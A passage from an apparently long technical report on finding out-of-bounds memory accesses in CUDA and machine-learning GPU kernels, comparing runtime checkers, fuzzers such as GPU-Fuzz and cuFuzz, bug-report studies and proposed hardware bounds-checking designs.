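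According to a reply in the PyTorch forum thread *Torch.cuda.memory_allocated() returns 0 if PYTORCH_NO_CUDA_MEMORY_CACHING = 1*, turning off the cache slows the program and disables some features, including CUDA Graphs, which launch a recorded sequence of kernels in one step. A developer therefore cannot test a program that depends on those features as it normally runs. Even with the cache off, checkers miss overruns that stay within a single allocation. This can happen when a view overruns into the rest of the tensor it refers to, or when a serving engine requests its key-value cache as one large tensor and divides it among users.

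Developers can also keep the pool and tell the checker about it. An allocator can use NVTX, NVIDIA's library for annotating programs, to declare a pool and the pieces it has assigned. Compute Sanitizer, which NVIDIA says supports NVTX by default, then reports an access to an unassigned part of the pool as an error. Binary instrumentation would still miss an overflow from one tensor into another directly after it, because the second tensor is valid memory. To catch these overflows, the allocator would have to leave some unused space after each tensor. The framework's developers also have to add the annotations, whereas anyone who runs PyTorch can turn off its cache.

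### cuCatch and its 56 tests

Fat pointers for CUDA predate the CUDA 13.1 option. *cuCatch* (Ibn Ziad, Damani and colleagues, 2023) describes a research tool from NVIDIA that combines a modified compiler with a modified driver. Whenever a program allocates memory, cuCatch adds an entry to a table with the starting address, the size and a random number called a tag. To connect each pointer to its entry, cuCatch stores the entry's number in the unused top bits of the 64-bit pointer. The prototype uses eight bits, enough for the first 240 allocations. For later ones, it keeps a separate map with a 4-byte entry number for every 32 bytes of memory.

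The compiler traces each memory access back to its base pointer, the pointer from which the kernel calculated the address. It looks up that pointer's bounds once and uses them to check every access derived from it. Ibn Ziad and colleagues give the example of a 96-byte array at address 1000. A loop through the array fails the check as soon as its address falls below 1000 or reaches 1096.

The order of these steps is essential. Suppose the compiler looked up the bounds again before each access, using the current address. Once the loop ran into the next array, the lookup would return that array's bounds, and the check would pass. This is the same mistake as in the third run of `scaleArray`.

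The tags help detect use after free, a different kind of error in which a program accesses memory it has already released. When a program frees an allocation, cuCatch clears its tag in the table, so an old pointer to that memory no longer matches.

To compare tools, Ibn Ziad and colleagues wrote 56 small CUDA tests, 44 of them with out-of-bounds accesses. Eight of the 44 test global memory, covering every combination of read or write, adjacent or distant target, and memory that only the GPU can use or that the CPU can also use. The other 36 cover local memory (16), shared memory (12) and accesses that cross from one field of a data structure into another (8). The remaining 12 tests cover use after free, use of local memory after its function has returned, and invalid attempts to free memory.

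cuCatch detected 40 of the 56 errors and Compute Sanitizer 20. CUDA itself reported four faulty requests to free memory without any checker. Compute Sanitizer caught the overruns into adjacent global memory but missed the four accesses that jumped to a distant allocation. In local and shared memory, it reported only accesses that left the whole region. The result for adjacent overruns depends on how CUDA happens to arrange the allocations, since `scaleArray` shows that memcheck can also miss an overrun of a single element.

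The 16 errors that cuCatch missed show what an allocation's bounds cannot reveal:

- All eight accesses from one field of a structure into another stayed inside the same allocation.
- Four accesses went from one private array of a thread to another. The part of the compiler in which cuCatch works receives those arrays as one block.
- Two accesses crossed between shared-memory buffers whose size the host code sets at launch, which CUDA reserves as one region.
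- Two were uses of freed memory that the program had already allocated again. The tool cannot put tags in pointers that the CPU also uses.

cuCatch can also miss out-of-bounds accesses inside memory pools. Ibn Ziad and colleagues acknowledge that it does not have the starting addresses of the pieces a custom allocator hands out. They suggest intercepting calls to the allocators in common GPU libraries such as CUB, Thrust and the RAPIDS memory manager, and adding each piece to the table, but the prototype does not do this.

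### The 2026 comparison

In November 2026, Chatterjee and colleagues compared four runtime checkers with KernelArmor, which analyses source code without running it, on the same 56 tests. GMOD, a research tool from 2018, surrounds each buffer with known values and periodically checks whether they have changed, so it cannot detect out-of-bounds reads. GPUShield is a hardware design that Lee and colleagues proposed in 2022.

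| Tests | Number | Compute Sanitizer | GMOD | GPUShield | cuCatch | KernelArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global memory, including fields of a structure | 16 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Local memory | 16 | 4 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 16 |
| Shared memory | 12 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 12 |
| Use after free and similar errors | 12 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 12 |
| All tests | 56 | 20 | 8 | 24 | 40 | 56 |
| Detection rate | | 35.7% | 14.3% | 42.9% | 71.4% | 100% |

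On the 44 out-of-bounds tests alone, Compute Sanitizer found 12 errors and cuCatch 30.

Chatterjee and colleagues copied the scores for GMOD and GPUShield from the 2023 paper. Those scores were estimates. Ibn Ziad and colleagues could not compile GMOD with their tests, and GPUShield needs hardware that nobody has built, so they worked out from the published descriptions which errors each tool would catch.

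The scores for Compute Sanitizer and cuCatch carry no such mark, so Chatterjee and colleagues probably ran both tools themselves. They used CUDA 13.1 for KernelArmor but do not state whether they compiled the tests with the CUDA 13.1 option. They probably did not, because Compute Sanitizer's score is the same in every category as in 2023, before the option existed, and they report that it missed accesses to distant allocations, which fat pointers are designed to catch. With the option, Compute Sanitizer would probably find the four global-memory errors of this kind and reach at least 24. It would still miss the eight accesses between fields of a structure.

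KernelArmor's perfect score does not account for false positives, because every test in the suite contains a bug. In one test, KernelArmor found that a mistake in the test itself makes an out-of-bounds access unreachable, so a runtime checker cannot report it.

The tests also don't measure how often a runtime checker misses a bug because nobody tried the right input, which is the most common reason to prefer static analysis. Apart from that one mistake, they are meant to trigger their bugs whenever they run, so they measure only how well a checker recognises an out-of-bounds access that happens. In a machine-learning framework, where a bug may occur only for certain tensor shapes, the detection rate could be considerably lower.

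### The cost of checking

Runtime checking can be slow enough to limit how many inputs a developer tries. Ibn Ziad and colleagues measured 176 programs and kernels on an RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer GPU from 2018. On average, cuCatch made them 19% slower, though five took more than twice as long. They ran 63 times slower on average with Compute Sanitizer than with cuCatch, which implies a slowdown of roughly 75 times compared with no checker. Part of the difference arises because Compute Sanitizer also checks for other errors, such as misaligned accesses.

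Most of the workloads came from scientific computing, 5G decoding, rendering and sample programs, so the figures may not apply to machine-learning kernels. The figures also exclude the time cuCatch spends updating its table when a program allocates memory, which the paper describes as negligible. NVIDIA says the compile-time option in CUDA 13.1 reduces the slowdown of Compute Sanitizer by nearly a factor of ten in some cases, not counting recompilation time.

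Checkers also take up GPU memory. cuCatch needs a fixed 160 MB for its table and the first level of its map, plus 12.5% of the size of any allocation that uses the map. For programs of realistic size, this was less than 20% of the memory they used. Compute Sanitizer keeps records for every kernel that is still running, so a program that launches many kernels at once can run out of memory. NVIDIA warns that the tool may miss errors in a launch if it cannot allocate records for it. A developer can avoid this by making the program wait for the GPU more often, which slows it further. A model that nearly fills the GPU may not fit while a checker is running, in which case the developer has to test a smaller one with different tensor shapes.

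Testing a kernel with every prompt length from 1 to 32,768 tokens takes about nine hours if each test takes one second. With a checker that makes each test take 75 times as long, it takes 28 days, and prompt length is only one of the sizes that can vary.

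## How many such bugs have been found in machine-learning code?

Nobody knows how many out-of-bounds accesses machine-learning kernels contain. Fuzzers found many of the recently discovered ones. A fuzzer generates large numbers of inputs, runs software on them and records those that cause errors. In 2026, a fuzzer called GPU-Fuzz found six out-of-bounds accesses in the kernels of PyTorch and TensorFlow. Another, cuFuzz, found 13 in other CUDA programs but none in the machine-learning code it tested. Public bug reports contain few clear cases.

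### How GPU-Fuzz chooses its inputs

Random parameters make poor tests for an operator, because the framework rejects most invalid combinations before it launches a kernel. Li and colleagues therefore wrote down the rules that make a call valid. For a convolution, which slides a small window of weights across an image, the main rule gives the height of the output:

H_out = (H_in + 2P − D × (K − 1) − 1) / S + 1

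Here K is the height of the window, and the stride S is the number of rows it moves at each step. The padding P is the number of extra rows at each of the top and bottom, and the dilation D is the spacing between the rows the window covers. An input of 128 rows with K = 5 and the other three parameters equal to 1 gives an output of 126 rows.

Two of the researchers spent about a month extracting 45 such constraints for 13 operators from the frameworks' documentation. GPU-Fuzz passes the constraints to Z3, an SMT solver, which returns one valid set of parameters. Solvers tend to return values at the edge of the permitted range, so for as long as the test runs, GPU-Fuzz repeatedly picks a parameter at random, forbids its current value and solves again. For example, if the first solution has a stride of 10, GPU-Fuzz can forbid that value to get a solution with a different stride.

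GPU-Fuzz then turns each solution into a call in PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle (Baidu's framework) and runs it under Compute Sanitizer. The operators cover convolution, pooling, padding, elementwise arithmetic, matrix multiplication and concatenation, but not attention or layer normalisation, which language models depend on.

### Seven invalid accesses among 13 bugs

GPU-Fuzz found 13 previously unknown bugs, seven of them invalid memory accesses.

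| Framework | Operator | Invalid access | Cause, according to Li and colleagues | What the user notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 2D transposed convolution | write outside a global buffer | wrong grid size | error from cuBLAS |
| PyTorch | adaptive average pooling | write outside a global buffer | flawed boundary check | nothing |
| PyTorch | adaptive max pooling | write outside a global buffer | flawed boundary check | nothing |
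| PyTorch | replication padding | write outside a global buffer | wrong grid size | nothing |
| PyTorch | 3D transposed convolution | read outside shared memory | wrong index | nothing |
| PyTorch | sparse matrix multiplication | misaligned write | wrong pointer arithmetic in NVIDIA's cuSPARSE library | nothing |
| TensorFlow | 2D convolution | read outside a global buffer | wrong index | nothing at first, then a crash |

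The misaligned write is a different kind of error, so six of the bugs are out-of-bounds accesses, and four of those were entirely silent. The other six bugs, including all four in PaddlePaddle, produced an error message. Typically an integer had overflowed while the host code was calculating the size of a tensor or a launch, or the framework had passed invalid parameters to cuDNN.

### Pooling to 67 million columns

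The adaptive average pooling call mentioned earlier takes a tensor of 40 channels, each with 40 rows and 40 columns. Its output has one row of 67,108,607 columns per channel, or 2,684,344,280 numbers in total. The output takes up 10.7 GB, which fits on the H100 that Li and colleagues used, but the count exceeds 2,147,483,647, the largest value a signed 32-bit integer can hold.

For output column *a*, the kernel averages a group of input columns that begins at *a* × 40 / 67,108,607, rounded down. The product *a* × 40 first exceeds the 32-bit limit at column 53,687,092. The correct product there is 2,147,483,680, but in 32 bits it wraps around to −2,147,483,616, and the division gives −32 instead of 32. The kernel would then start reading at a position 32 numbers before the beginning of the row. In the first row of the first channel, that is 128 bytes before the start of the tensor.

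PyTorch's kernel seems to do this arithmetic in 32 bits. An error trace in the PyTorch forum thread *CUDA Exception* shows that the kernel receives the heights and widths as 32-bit integers. PyTorch issue 176784, *AdaptiveAvgPool2d* (March 2026), reports a 32-bit overflow in the formula for the start of the group that causes an out-of-bounds read. However, Li and colleagues recorded a write and attributed it to a boundary check. The same call may trigger two bugs, or the issue may describe a separate one.

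The paper's second worked example is a transposed convolution with a stride of 200, which turns an input of 40,000 rows into an output of about eight million rows. The host code stores a 64-bit element count in a 32-bit integer and calculates the grid from the truncated number. According to the paper, the grid is then too small and the threads write outside the buffer. But a grid that is too small would only leave some elements uncomputed, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

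The bad write may have come from an integer overflow. Compute Sanitizer reported it in block 4,194,446. If the blocks had 512 threads, the indices in that block would start at 2,147,556,352, just past the signed 32-bit limit. An index that wrapped around to a negative number would lead to an address before the buffer, which is where Compute Sanitizer located the write.

### Do the bugs remain?

Li and colleagues tested PyTorch 2.3.1, from June 2024, which is ten minor versions behind the July 2026 release, 2.13.0. By the time the paper appeared in February 2026, PyTorch's developers had fixed the shared-memory read in 3D transposed convolution. The developers of the three frameworks had confirmed 11 of the other bugs but had not yet responded to the report of the misaligned write. The March 2026 issue suggests that adaptive average pooling still had an overflow long after version 2.3.1. The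 status of the other kernels in current releases is unclear.

Index overflow is a recurring problem in PyTorch, partly because the fix makes kernels slower. An earlier change, *Use int64_t index type in multiplications to avoid integer overflow in max_pool2d*, made two pooling kernels at least 10% slower for some shapes, although complete models showed no major slowdown. A PyTorch guide to choosing between 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic therefore advises against converting every index. It recommends finding the expression that can overflow and, if that expression runs once per element, compiling two versions of the kernel.

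Overflow can happen with realistic inputs. The `roi_align` operator in torchvision, PyTorch's image library, cuts regions of interest out of an image's features and resizes them. *Fix bus error or segfault from roi_align with large batchsize* (zy1git, 2026), proposed to torchvision in March 2026, reports that with too many output elements the CPU version crashes and the CUDA version silently returns zeros. It gives the example of the object detector Faster R-CNN running on a batch of 172 images, or about 172,000 regions.

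With the usual 256 channels and 7 × 7 values per region, each region has 12,544 output elements. At 1,000 regions per image, a batch of 171 images gives 2,145,024,000 elements, just under the 32-bit limit, and a batch of 172 gives 2,157,568,000, just over it. The zeros do not prove that the GPU kernel wrote out of bounds, because the kernel may not have run. The host code fills the output with zeros before the launch and used to pass the number of threads as a 32-bit integer. If that number wrapped around to a negative value, the launch may well have started no threads and left the zeros in place.

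### From 26 errors to 13 bugs

Li and colleagues also compared GPU-Fuzz with NNSmith, an older fuzzer that generates whole neural networks and looks for inconsistent results. They ran each tool on PyTorch five times for four hours.

| Average per four-hour run | NNSmith | GPU-Fuzz |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 19,063 | 51,860 |
| Memory errors | 0 | 26 |
| Configuration errors | 0 | 80 |
| Inconsistent results | 293 | 0 |
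| Exceptions | 3 | 0 |

The paper does not explain how its 26 memory errors per run relate to its total of 13 bugs in three frameworks, of which only six are invalid accesses in PyTorch. Most likely, the 26 are failing tests or separate error reports, several of which share a cause, and the 13 are distinct faults that the researchers sorted out by hand and reported to developers. One wrong grid calculation can cause failures for many strides and tensor shapes. The total of 13 is therefore the better estimate of the number of programming mistakes, and the 26 measures how often the fuzzer hit one, about once in 2,000 tests.

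NNSmith's networks may have caused out-of-bounds accesses even though it reported none, because it searches for wrong results and would miss a stray write that leaves the output unchanged.

### cuFuzz and whole programs

cuFuzz, the fuzzer that Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis built at NVIDIA, changes the input of a complete CUDA program, such as the bytes of an image file or a list of tensor sizes. It relies on coverage, a record of which jumps between stretches of code a run has taken. If a modified input makes the program take a new jump, the fuzzer keeps that input and modifies it further. In this way it works its way past the early checks that reject malformed files.

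Ordinary fuzzers record coverage only of CPU code. cuFuzz also records coverage of GPU code, using the binary instrumentation tool NVBit. NVBit and Compute Sanitizer cannot run in the same process, so cuFuzz starts separate processes to check for invalid accesses, reads of uninitialised memory and data races between threads.

Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis tested nine open-source benchmark programs and five NVIDIA libraries. They ran eight versions of the fuzzer on each, three times for 24 hours per run, for a total of 8,064 GPU hours. Together, the versions found 43 previously unknown bugs, 19 of them in the NVIDIA libraries.

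| Software | Out-of-bounds accesses on the GPU | Data races | Reads of uninitialised memory | Bugs in CPU code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine benchmark programs | 7 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 24 |
| Image libraries nvTIFF, nvJPEG and nvJPEG2000 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| cuDNN | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| cuBLAS | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 13 | 5 | 12 | 13 | 43 |

All six out-of-bounds accesses in the image libraries were writes. One of the benchmark programs computes attention, but its only bug was in the CPU code. In cuDNN, two convolution kernels read uninitialized memory, and a third had a data race in shared memory. Such bugs can also make results wrong or unpredictable, but none of the three kernels accessed memory out of bounds. By publication, developers had fixed every bug except the three in cuDNN, which they had confirmed.

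In 24-hour test campaigns, a checker found no out-of-bounds accesses in cuDNN or cuBLAS, but the tests covered only a small part of each library. The cuDNN test program performs a 3D convolution with six adjustable sizes, and the cuBLAS program multiplies matrices with four. Still, these kernels are among the most heavily used in machine learning.

In its default configuration, with its checkers on, cuFuzz found 36 of the 43 bugs. With all its checkers off, it found nine, and a standard CPU fuzzer without GPU checkers found 11. The bugs found in these two setups were all crashes in CPU code, so neither found any of the 30 bugs in GPU code, including the 13 out-of-bounds accesses.

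### Testing a kernel without its program

Earlier GPU fuzzers called individual kernels with generated arguments. To compare this approach with whole-program fuzzing, Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis wrote test programs that did this for 22 kernels from the nine benchmarks. Fuzzing the kernels separately found six of the 14 GPU bugs that whole-program fuzzing had found, and raised 16 false positives. For invalid memory accesses alone, it found three of seven bugs and raised 12 false positives.

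The false positives came from arguments that the host code would never pass. In `lud`, a matrix factorisation program, the host code calculates the number of blocks from the size of the matrix. The fuzzer varied the two independently, so threads ran past the end of a buffer that is always large enough in the real program.

The missed bugs have the opposite explanation, which is that the test programs had safeguards that the real host code lacked. `seam-carving`, an image-resizing program, never checked whether its CUDA memory allocation had succeeded. When an image was too large for the GPU, the allocation failed, the program launched its kernel anyway, and the kernel read from an invalid address. The test program for that kernel did check, so the bug could not occur there.

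Such an alarm is false only for the program in question. Another caller could pass the same kernel a mismatched grid and a short buffer, and the access would then be a real bug. Whether a kernel counts as faulty therefore depends on its contract, and none of these kernels had a written contract. Any tool that examines kernels in isolation will have the same problem, whether or not it runs them.

### What bug reports contain

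Fuzzers find bugs that nobody had reported. To study reported bugs, Gao and colleagues collected all 9,099 issues that users and developers had filed on GitHub for seven libraries used for language models: FlashInfer, FlashAttention, Triton, CUTLASS, DeepGEMM, xFormers and bitsandbytes. They kept the 3,181 closed reports of concrete failures and sampled 300 of them, in proportion to each library's share.

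Two researchers independently assigned each sampled report one cause. They attributed seven cases (2.3%) to improper memory access, four (1.3%) to incorrect indexing, and 76 to incompatible software versions. If the sample is representative, roughly 115 of the 3,181 reports fall into the two memory-related categories.

Neither category consists only of out-of-bounds accesses. Improper memory access also covers wrong masks and aliasing, and the published examples, one for each category (the FlashInfer and xFormers cases described earlier), do not show that a kernel accessed memory outside its buffer. Some out-of-bounds accesses may also be among the 12 mismatched tensor layouts or the six errors in managing resources such as shared memory. The reports include at least one illegal access that Compute Sanitizer detected, in a matrix-multiplication kernel. Eleven therefore only roughly indicates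 how many of the 300 involve out-of-bounds accesses.

An older count, *Characterizing and Detecting CUDA Program Bugs* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2019), has similar results. It covers 319 bugs that developers had already fixed in five open-source projects, most of which did some form of machine learning, including speech recognition and convolutional networks. Of the 319 bugs, 217 involved kernel execution, and the rest involved host code preparing or releasing resources. There were 36 memory-related bugs, including 20 unauthorised memory accesses and 13 memory leaks.

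The 20 accesses make up about 9% of the kernel bugs. In the 2026 study, the 11 memory and indexing cases also make up about 9% of the 119 bugs that originated in the kernel libraries. The categories differ too much for the matching percentages to be meaningful, but memory errors were not a large share of the bugs in either study.

Wu and colleagues thought CPU programming methods could handle most memory bugs, and built a tool for synchronisation errors instead. Seven years later, fuzzers were still finding missing guards. One bug that cuFuzz found, in the image filter `boxfilter`, is the same mistake as in the unguarded adding kernel.

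*A Study of PyTorch Bug Patterns and Memory Related Challenges* examined 1,678 closed PyTorch issues from January 2020 to March 2023 and found that indexing errors were the most frequent kind of memory bug. This ranking gives little indication of how common indexing errors are among all bugs.

### Rare, or rarely noticed?

Bug reports include few out-of-bounds accesses. Such accesses may be rare in machine-learning kernels, or common but silent, so that users seldom report them.

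There is good reason to think out-of-bounds accesses are rare in machine-learning code. Popular kernels run very often on ordinary shapes, and users would probably notice frequent corruption of weights or outputs. The two calls that Li and colleagues describe in detail are far from ordinary use. The fuzzer found no out-of-bounds accesses in the machine-learning libraries that Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis tested.

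Gao and colleagues' selection method, however, would miss many silent bugs. They kept only closed issues, looked for titles with words such as "crash" and "wrong", and replaced any report whose cause remained uncertain. A bug that occasionally made a model produce a wrong number, and whose cause was never found, would not appear in the sample. The 2019 data also lean towards visible failures. Of the 31 kernel bugs that Wu and colleagues attributed to poor management of memory and other resources, 22 crashed the program and only two showed up as a failed test. Silent bugs of this type may have been rare in those projects, or the developers may have fixed only the bugs they noticed.

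Users also misread the errors that do appear. In *Illegal memory access error in torch.max_pool2d*, a PyTorch user reports that the error occurs whenever images exceed a certain size and assumes that the GPU has run out of memory. In *CUDA Exception*, a user encountered an illegal address error in PyTorch 2.4's adaptive average pooling kernel after one and a half passes through the training data. The launch had 8 × 2 blocks of 32 × 8 threads, so the output was probably no larger than 256 columns by 16 rows, far too small to cause an overflow. The user printed all the tensor sizes and saw nothing wrong. The discussion does not establish whether the fault lay in PyTorch or elsewhere in the program.

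The fuzzing results also suggest that these bugs often go unnoticed. Five of GPU-Fuzz's seven invalid accesses gave the user no error, and cuFuzz caught none of its 13 without a checker. GPU-Fuzz may also have missed bugs that occur with ordinary tensor shapes. If PyTorch's memory pool was on during the tests, it would have hidden overruns between small tensors from the checker, whereas a 10 GB tensor gets its own allocation. This may partly explain why the list contains so many giant tensors.

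The mature kernels of the large frameworks seem unlikely to corrupt memory often at common tensor shapes, but the issue trackers cannot show that silent bugs are rare. The evidence is thinnest for new and specialised kernels, such as attention for language models, which GPU-Fuzz did not test. KernelArmor's static analysis later found bugs in such kernels. Answering the question directly would require running ordinary training and inference jobs under a checker, with each tensor in its own allocation, which none of these studies did.

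### What fuzzing leaves untested

Fuzzing removes one weakness of runtime checkers, their dependence on inputs that a programmer thought of. It would find the missing guard in the adding kernel almost immediately, because nearly every array length triggers the bug. Each bug it reports comes with an input that reproduces it, which helps developers more than a warning that a bug might exist.

But a fuzzer tests only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. An attention kernel whose batch size, prompt length, number of heads and head size can each range from 1 to 4,096 has about 280 trillion possible shapes. At GPU-Fuzz's rate of 3.6 tests per second, testing them all would take about 2.5 million years. GPU fuzzing is slow because every test normally starts CUDA afresh, which limits it to tens of runs per second even for small programs. cuFuzz can keep one process alive for many tests. With this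 option, it found three bugs that no other version found, but the option gave no gain for three of the 14 programs, for example where the test program had to allocate large buffers anew for each input.

Code coverage helps less with tensor shapes than with image files. A malformed file may send a program down a new path, but a kernel that computes an index and writes to it executes the same instructions whether or not the index is in bounds. By default, cuFuzz passes an input to its checkers only if the input takes a new path through the code, so a shape that causes an overrun on a path already seen may never be checked. When Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis had cuFuzz check every input, it found 28 bugs instead of 36, mainly because the 24-hour run ended before it had explored enough of the code.

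GPU-Fuzz solves constraints instead of relying on coverage, but its constraints describe only which calls are valid, not how the kernel calculates its index. Z3 can therefore supply a valid stride and image size, but it has no information for choosing the ones that push the index past the end of the buffer. Extending the tool to another family of operators takes 100 to 150 lines of code, and the frameworks have hundreds of operators. If four hours of such tests produce no error, the developer knows only that the checker found no problem in about 50,000 particular calls, and other calls could still fail.

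## Why not check every access while the model runs in production?

A developer who cannot test every tensor shape could leave a checker on permanently, so that it checks memory accesses on the inputs users send, including shapes nobody thought to test. The usual objection is that this is too slow. At the roughly 75-fold slowdown measured for Compute Sanitizer, a reply that normally takes ten seconds would take more than twelve minutes. Designs published since 2022 have much lower overhead, between 0.2% and 13% on average, though the lowest figures come from simulated chips.

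### CuSafe: a tag in the pointer, bounds beside the buffer

*CuSafe* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that runs on ordinary NVIDIA GPUs. Like any bounds checker, it has to find the bounds of the buffer each pointer belongs to. To do this, it puts a tag in the pointer and stores the buffer's bounds in GPU memory, next to the buffer.

A scheme of this kind works in three steps:

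1. When the program allocates a buffer, the checker reserves a little extra space, writes the bounds there and returns a pointer with a tag in its unused top bits.
2. The kernel adds an offset to the pointer. The addition leaves the top bits alone, so the new address still has the tag.
3. Before the access, extra instructions use the tag to find the bounds and compare the address with them.

Storing bounds beside the buffer saves memory. CuSafe adds 0.3% to a program's memory use, about 240 MB on a GPU with 80 GB, whereas cuCatch's map takes 12.5% of each allocation that needs it. But after a program frees a buffer, new data may overwrite the old bounds, and a checker that follows an outdated pointer then reads meaningless numbers. CuSafe reduces this risk by randomising virtual addresses and by tracking "epochs" of the stack, where functions keep their private arrays.

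Lu and colleagues tested detection on 33 programs and report better coverage than any existing GPU checker. They measured speed on 44 programs, including the language models Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and found an average slowdown of 13%. The slowdown for Llama 3 8B is under 15%, according to *CuSafe*, the open-source tool's project page. These language-model results matter because most earlier measurements came from scientific and graphics programs.

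With a 13% slowdown, an operator who needs 1,000 GPUs to serve a model would need about 1,130. Some operators would buy the extra GPUs for protection against silent corruption, but kernel developers have resisted smaller slowdowns. PyTorch, for example, advises against converting every index to 64 bits after slowdowns of about 10% in two pooling kernels.

NVIDIA's own software checker, cuCatch, is further from production use. Ibn Ziad Hassan, one of its developers, announced in December 2025 that it had become publicly available in CUDA 13.1. The compile-time option in that release is for debugging only.

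### What the hardware proposals would change

Software checks add instructions and use registers that the kernel could otherwise use. A circuit on the chip can check the address while the memory access is under way.

GPUShield, the 2022 design by Lee and colleagues, adds a checking unit beside the load-store unit, the part of a GPU core that carries out memory accesses. At each kernel launch, the driver writes a table of the start and size of every buffer the kernel receives. It also gives each buffer a random number and puts an encrypted copy of it in the top bits of the buffer's pointer, which makes it hard for an attacker to forge a pointer to another buffer.

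NVIDIA GPUs execute threads in warps, groups of 32 that carry out the same instruction together. GPUShield's checking unit finds the lowest and highest address in the warp and compares only those two with the bounds. Kernels use few buffers (6.5 on average across 145 benchmark programs, and never more than 34), so a four-entry cache nearly always holds the right bounds and the unit rarely has to fetch them from main memory. On nine programs, the average slowdown was 0.8%.

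*Let-Me-In*, or LMI, does without the table. Lee, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Let-Me-In*, round every allocation up to a power of two and align it to a multiple of its own size. Five bits at the top of the pointer are then enough to encode the size:

E = log₂(rounded size) − 8 + 1

The 8 comes from the smallest allocation, which is 256 bytes, or 2⁸. An array of 4,000 bytes gets 4,096 bytes, or 2¹², so E is 5. Within this buffer, only the lowest 12 bits of the address may change. LMI adds a small circuit to each integer arithmetic unit that compares a pointer before and after each calculation. If a higher bit has changed, the pointer has left the buffer, and the circuit sets E to zero.

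LMI raises an error only when a thread uses the invalidated pointer to access memory. Loops often move a pointer one step past the end of a buffer and then finish without using it, so raising the error immediately would cause false positives. LMI needs a compiler that marks which instructions calculate pointers, and it rejects kernels that convert integers into pointers.

The average slowdown was 0.22% on 28 programs, including the language model BERT and several image networks. The same check in software, without the new circuits, slowed the programs by 87% on average. Rounding up allocation sizes increased memory use by 18.73% on average and by more than 85% in two programs. A serving engine that requested a 40 GB key-value cache would need an allocation of 64 GiB, about 69 GB.

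Rounding also changes what LMI can detect. With 1,000 elements, the unguarded adding kernel's out-of-bounds writes all land in the padding, as they do in PyTorch's memory pool. LMI doesn't report them, but they don't corrupt any other buffer.

*GPUArmor* (Ibn Ziad, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes hardware support for the method behind cuCatch. One new instruction looks up the record of a buffer's bounds and tag, and others carry out the checks. The records are stored in a search tree in GPU memory, and each processing unit has a cache for eight of them.

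A study of 28 kernels that NVIDIA's product groups use to guide chip design led to the choice of a tree and a small cache. Some of these kernels could reach more than 1,000 allocations, but none worked with more than a few at once. GPUShield cannot handle the larger programs reliably, because newer processors use 57 bits for an address, which leaves seven for the buffer's number, enough for only 128 buffers. A recommendation model in a separate set of benchmarks had 3,012 allocations.

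On a simulated A100-generation chip, GPUArmor slowed the 28 kernels by 8% on average, compared with 36% for cuCatch. About two percentage points of that 8% came from the checks, and the rest arose because the inserted instructions kept the compiler from optimising the kernels as well. A second mode needs no recompilation and slowed the kernels by 2.2%, so it could cover libraries such as cuBLAS whose source code users do not have. Its detection is weaker, because if an access lands in another live buffer, the hardware detects it only if the tags differ, which they do in 99.2% of cases.

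| Scheme | Required change | Average slowdown | Extra GPU memory | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CuSafe | none in the chip | 13% | 0.3% | 44 programs on existing GPUs |
| GPUShield | checking unit, two small caches, new driver | 0.8% | under 0.3 MB per kernel | simulation, 9 programs |
| LMI | circuits in the integer units, new compiler and allocator | 0.22% | 18.73% | simulation, 28 programs |
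| GPUArmor | new instructions, small cache, new compiler | 8% | 0.0005% | simulation, 28 kernels |
| GPUArmor without recompiling | the same chip, existing kernels | 2.2% | under 0.001% | simulation, 28 kernels |

The simulated averages depend heavily on which programs are tested. When the LMI researchers simulated GPUShield on their own benchmarks, it slowed a sequence-alignment program by 42.5% and an LSTM, a type of neural network, by 24%. Both programs access scattered addresses, which put pressure on GPUShield's small cache. GPUArmor caused a 65% slowdown in a test where each of the 32 threads in a warp accessed a different buffer.

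No GPU on sale is known to use any of these designs. Lu and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that existing solutions either need hardware or software that commodity GPUs lack, or are too slow for real use. GPUArmor may have the best chance of adoption because all five of its designers work at NVIDIA.

*CHERI-SIMT* (Naylor, Joannou and colleagues, 2026) brings another design, capabilities, to GPUs. A capability is a pointer that contains its own bounds and permissions, and the hardware refuses any access outside them. CHERI, the CPU technology that CHERI-SIMT builds on, uses 128-bit pointers, twice the usual size. The LMI paper describes this as a problem for GPUs, where thousands of threads already compete for registers.

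### Languages that check by rule

Some languages include bounds checking in their definition, so programmers cannot forget it. Two of them handle a failed check in opposite ways.

The WebGPU standard lets web pages run code on a visitor's GPU. Since that code may come from anyone, the standard forbids access to memory outside the page's buffers, but it does not require an out-of-bounds access to raise an error. A read may instead return zero or a value from elsewhere in the same buffer, and a write may have no effect or land elsewhere in that buffer. Browsers often keep accesses in bounds by clamping, which means replacing an index that is too large with the last valid one.

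Clamping protects other programs' data but can still produce wrong results. Suppose a kernel runs four blocks of 256 threads, and each thread writes its own index into a 1,000-element array without a guard. After clamping, threads 1,000 to 1,023 all write to element 999. That element should hold 999, but it may end up with any value from 999 to 1,023, and no error message appears.

Futhark, a functional language for writing GPU programs, reports out-of-bounds accesses as errors. A GPU thread cannot easily stop the whole program, so a thread that finds an invalid index records the failure in a fixed location in GPU memory and stops its own work. Kernels launched afterwards check that location first and do nothing if it contains a failure. The host code reports the failure when it next needs a result. In 2021, Troels Henriksen, Futhark's main developer, tested the checks on 19 benchmark programs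 and found that they added an average of 4% to the running time on an AMD GPU and 6% on an NVIDIA GPU.

These low overheads depend partly on the language. Futhark programs contain no arbitrary communication between threads, so a thread can stop early without leaving others waiting for it. CUDA kernels can contain such communication. Hand-written guards in ordinary GPU code usually add little overhead, but Lee and colleagues measured overheads of up to 76% for bounds tests of the kind found in a data-clustering kernel. The overhead came from the extra instructions and from threads in the same warp taking different paths.

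### Leaving out the checks that cannot fail

Many checks are unnecessary because the index can never be too large for the buffer. GPUShield's compiler looks for these cases before the program runs. For each instruction that calculates an address, it traces the base pointer and the index back to their origins. It then works out the largest possible index from constants in the host code and known limits such as the number of threads, and compares it with the size of the buffer.

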